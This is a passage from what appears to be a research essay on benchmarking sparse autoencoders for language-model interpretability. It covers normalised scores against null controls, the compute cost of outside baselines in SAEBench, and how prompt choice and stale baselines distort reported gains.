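A strong control also makes the normalised score noisier, because it shrinks the denominator. Over three seeds, the trained SAE's raw score had a standard deviation of 0.049, compared with 0.027 for the frozen decoder and 0.038 for the soft-frozen one. If the runs are independent and the skyline is exact, the normalised score of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.10, and the normalised score of −0.06 has a standard error of about 0.26. The smallest reliable difference between two SAEs grows for the same reason.

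The choice can change which SAE ranks first. Normalising does not change the order if every SAE has the same control, but in their frozen-control protocol, Korznikov and colleagues train new controls for each design. Their JumpReLU SAE scored 0.722, slightly above BatchTopK's 0.720. JumpReLU's frozen-decoder control scored 0.591, which puts its normalised score at 0.47, below BatchTopK's 0.51. The raw difference is far too small to matter, but the example shows how a design can drop in the ranking because its control scored well.

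A suite's designers should choose its controls before anyone sees the results, and specify what each one prevents the SAE from learning. They should also report the raw scores, because the normalised score can't be interpreted without them. For RAVEL, it seems most sensible to use a frozen decoder as the zero point and report the soft-frozen result separately.

If random directions set the zero point, a score of 0.51 means the SAE gets about halfway from random directions to MDAS, a method users could run themselves.

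### What the baselines would cost

Most outside baselines don't depend on the SAE. A linear probe at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has the same accuracy whichever SAE it is compared with, so a suite has to run it only once per model and layer. SAEBench already reuses some work this way, such as stored activations and the trained probes that several metrics share.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how long each part takes on a consumer graphics card, for SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

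| Metric | Minutes per SAE | Minutes of setup |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 26 | 33 |
| Loss recovered and other core measures | 9 | 0 |
| SCR | 6 | 22 |
| TPP | 2 | 5 |
| Sparse probing | 3 | 15 |
| Autointerp | 9 | 0 |
| Unlearning | 10 | 33 |
| RAVEL | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 110 | 152 |

The paper's text gives totals of 65 and 107 minutes, which are the table's totals without RAVEL. The setup column adds up to 153 because of rounding.

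Testing $n$ SAEs at one layer takes $152 + 110n$ minutes. Testing the suite's 126 SAEs for each model would therefore take about 234 hours, if SAEs of every width take equally long.

These estimates assume that an outside method takes as long as an SAE on the same metric. Linear probes would add 3 minutes for the probing tasks, and removing probe or difference-in-means directions would add 8 minutes for SCR and TPP together. Neurons and PCA would add 18 minutes for autointerp, and PCA and k-means would add another 18 minutes for loss recovered. A mask on neurons would add 45 minutes for RAVEL. MDAS makes ten passes through the data instead of two, so it could take up to 225 minutes if each pass takes equally long. Testing RMU and a refusal probe on the unlearning questions would add 20 minutes.

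The total is 337 minutes, about as long as testing three more SAEs, and adds a little over 2% to the time needed for the full collection. It leaves out the fine-tuning for RMU and any new steering tasks, so the true figure would be higher, but still modest. Someone testing only six SAEs would need about 40% more time, but could avoid this by downloading stored baseline scores for the same model and layer.

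The estimate is also compatible with SAEBench's speed target. Karvonen and colleagues wanted an evaluation to finish within one to two hours per SAE, not counting setup.

Null controls take more compute than the other baselines because they have to match the SAE's design and sparsity, so each new design needs its own. Testing three controls would add 330 minutes for each combination of design and sparsity level, not counting the time to train them. A PCA baseline that keeps only the largest components also needs a separate run for each L0, but not for each design.

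### Keeping the baselines strong

Storing baseline scores saves time, but the scores go out of date. A team proposing a new SAE has much more reason to tune it carefully than to improve the baselines it hopes to beat. After a few years, a suite could be comparing the latest SAEs with baselines that few researchers still use.

Prompts are especially easy to neglect. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers amplified a group of SAE latents to improve Gemma-2-2B's classification of film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows F1 scores for four prompt wordings.

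| Prompt | Unedited model | With latents amplified | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3 | 82.5 | 37.2 |
| 2 | 68.5 | 83.5 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 80.3 | 86.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 3.0 |

With the first prompt, the SAE appears to add 37 points. But switching to the fourth prompt adds 41 points without any SAE, and the SAE then adds only 3 more. A suite that stored the first prompt as its baseline would overstate the SAE's benefit about twelvefold.

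The suite's maintainers are the obvious people to maintain a small core of baselines, because they already keep the code running and have no single new design to promote. However, they are often SAE researchers and may not know the best current way to prompt or fine-tune a model. Open submissions would help, because developers of rival methods, like SAE developers, have a reason to make their methods as strong as possible. AxBench's public leaderboard accepts new methods, including HyperSteer, which is listed above prompting. Both groups could overfit to public test questions, so the maintainers would need to keep some tasks private or replace them from time to time.

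Each update would change the normalised scores of old SAEs. If someone improved the RAVEL skyline from 0.87 to 0.92, the BatchTopK SAE's score would fall from 0.51 to 0.44 even though the SAE had not changed. A paper should therefore name the baseline version it used, and the suite should keep every raw score so that readers can recalculate older results against the current baselines.
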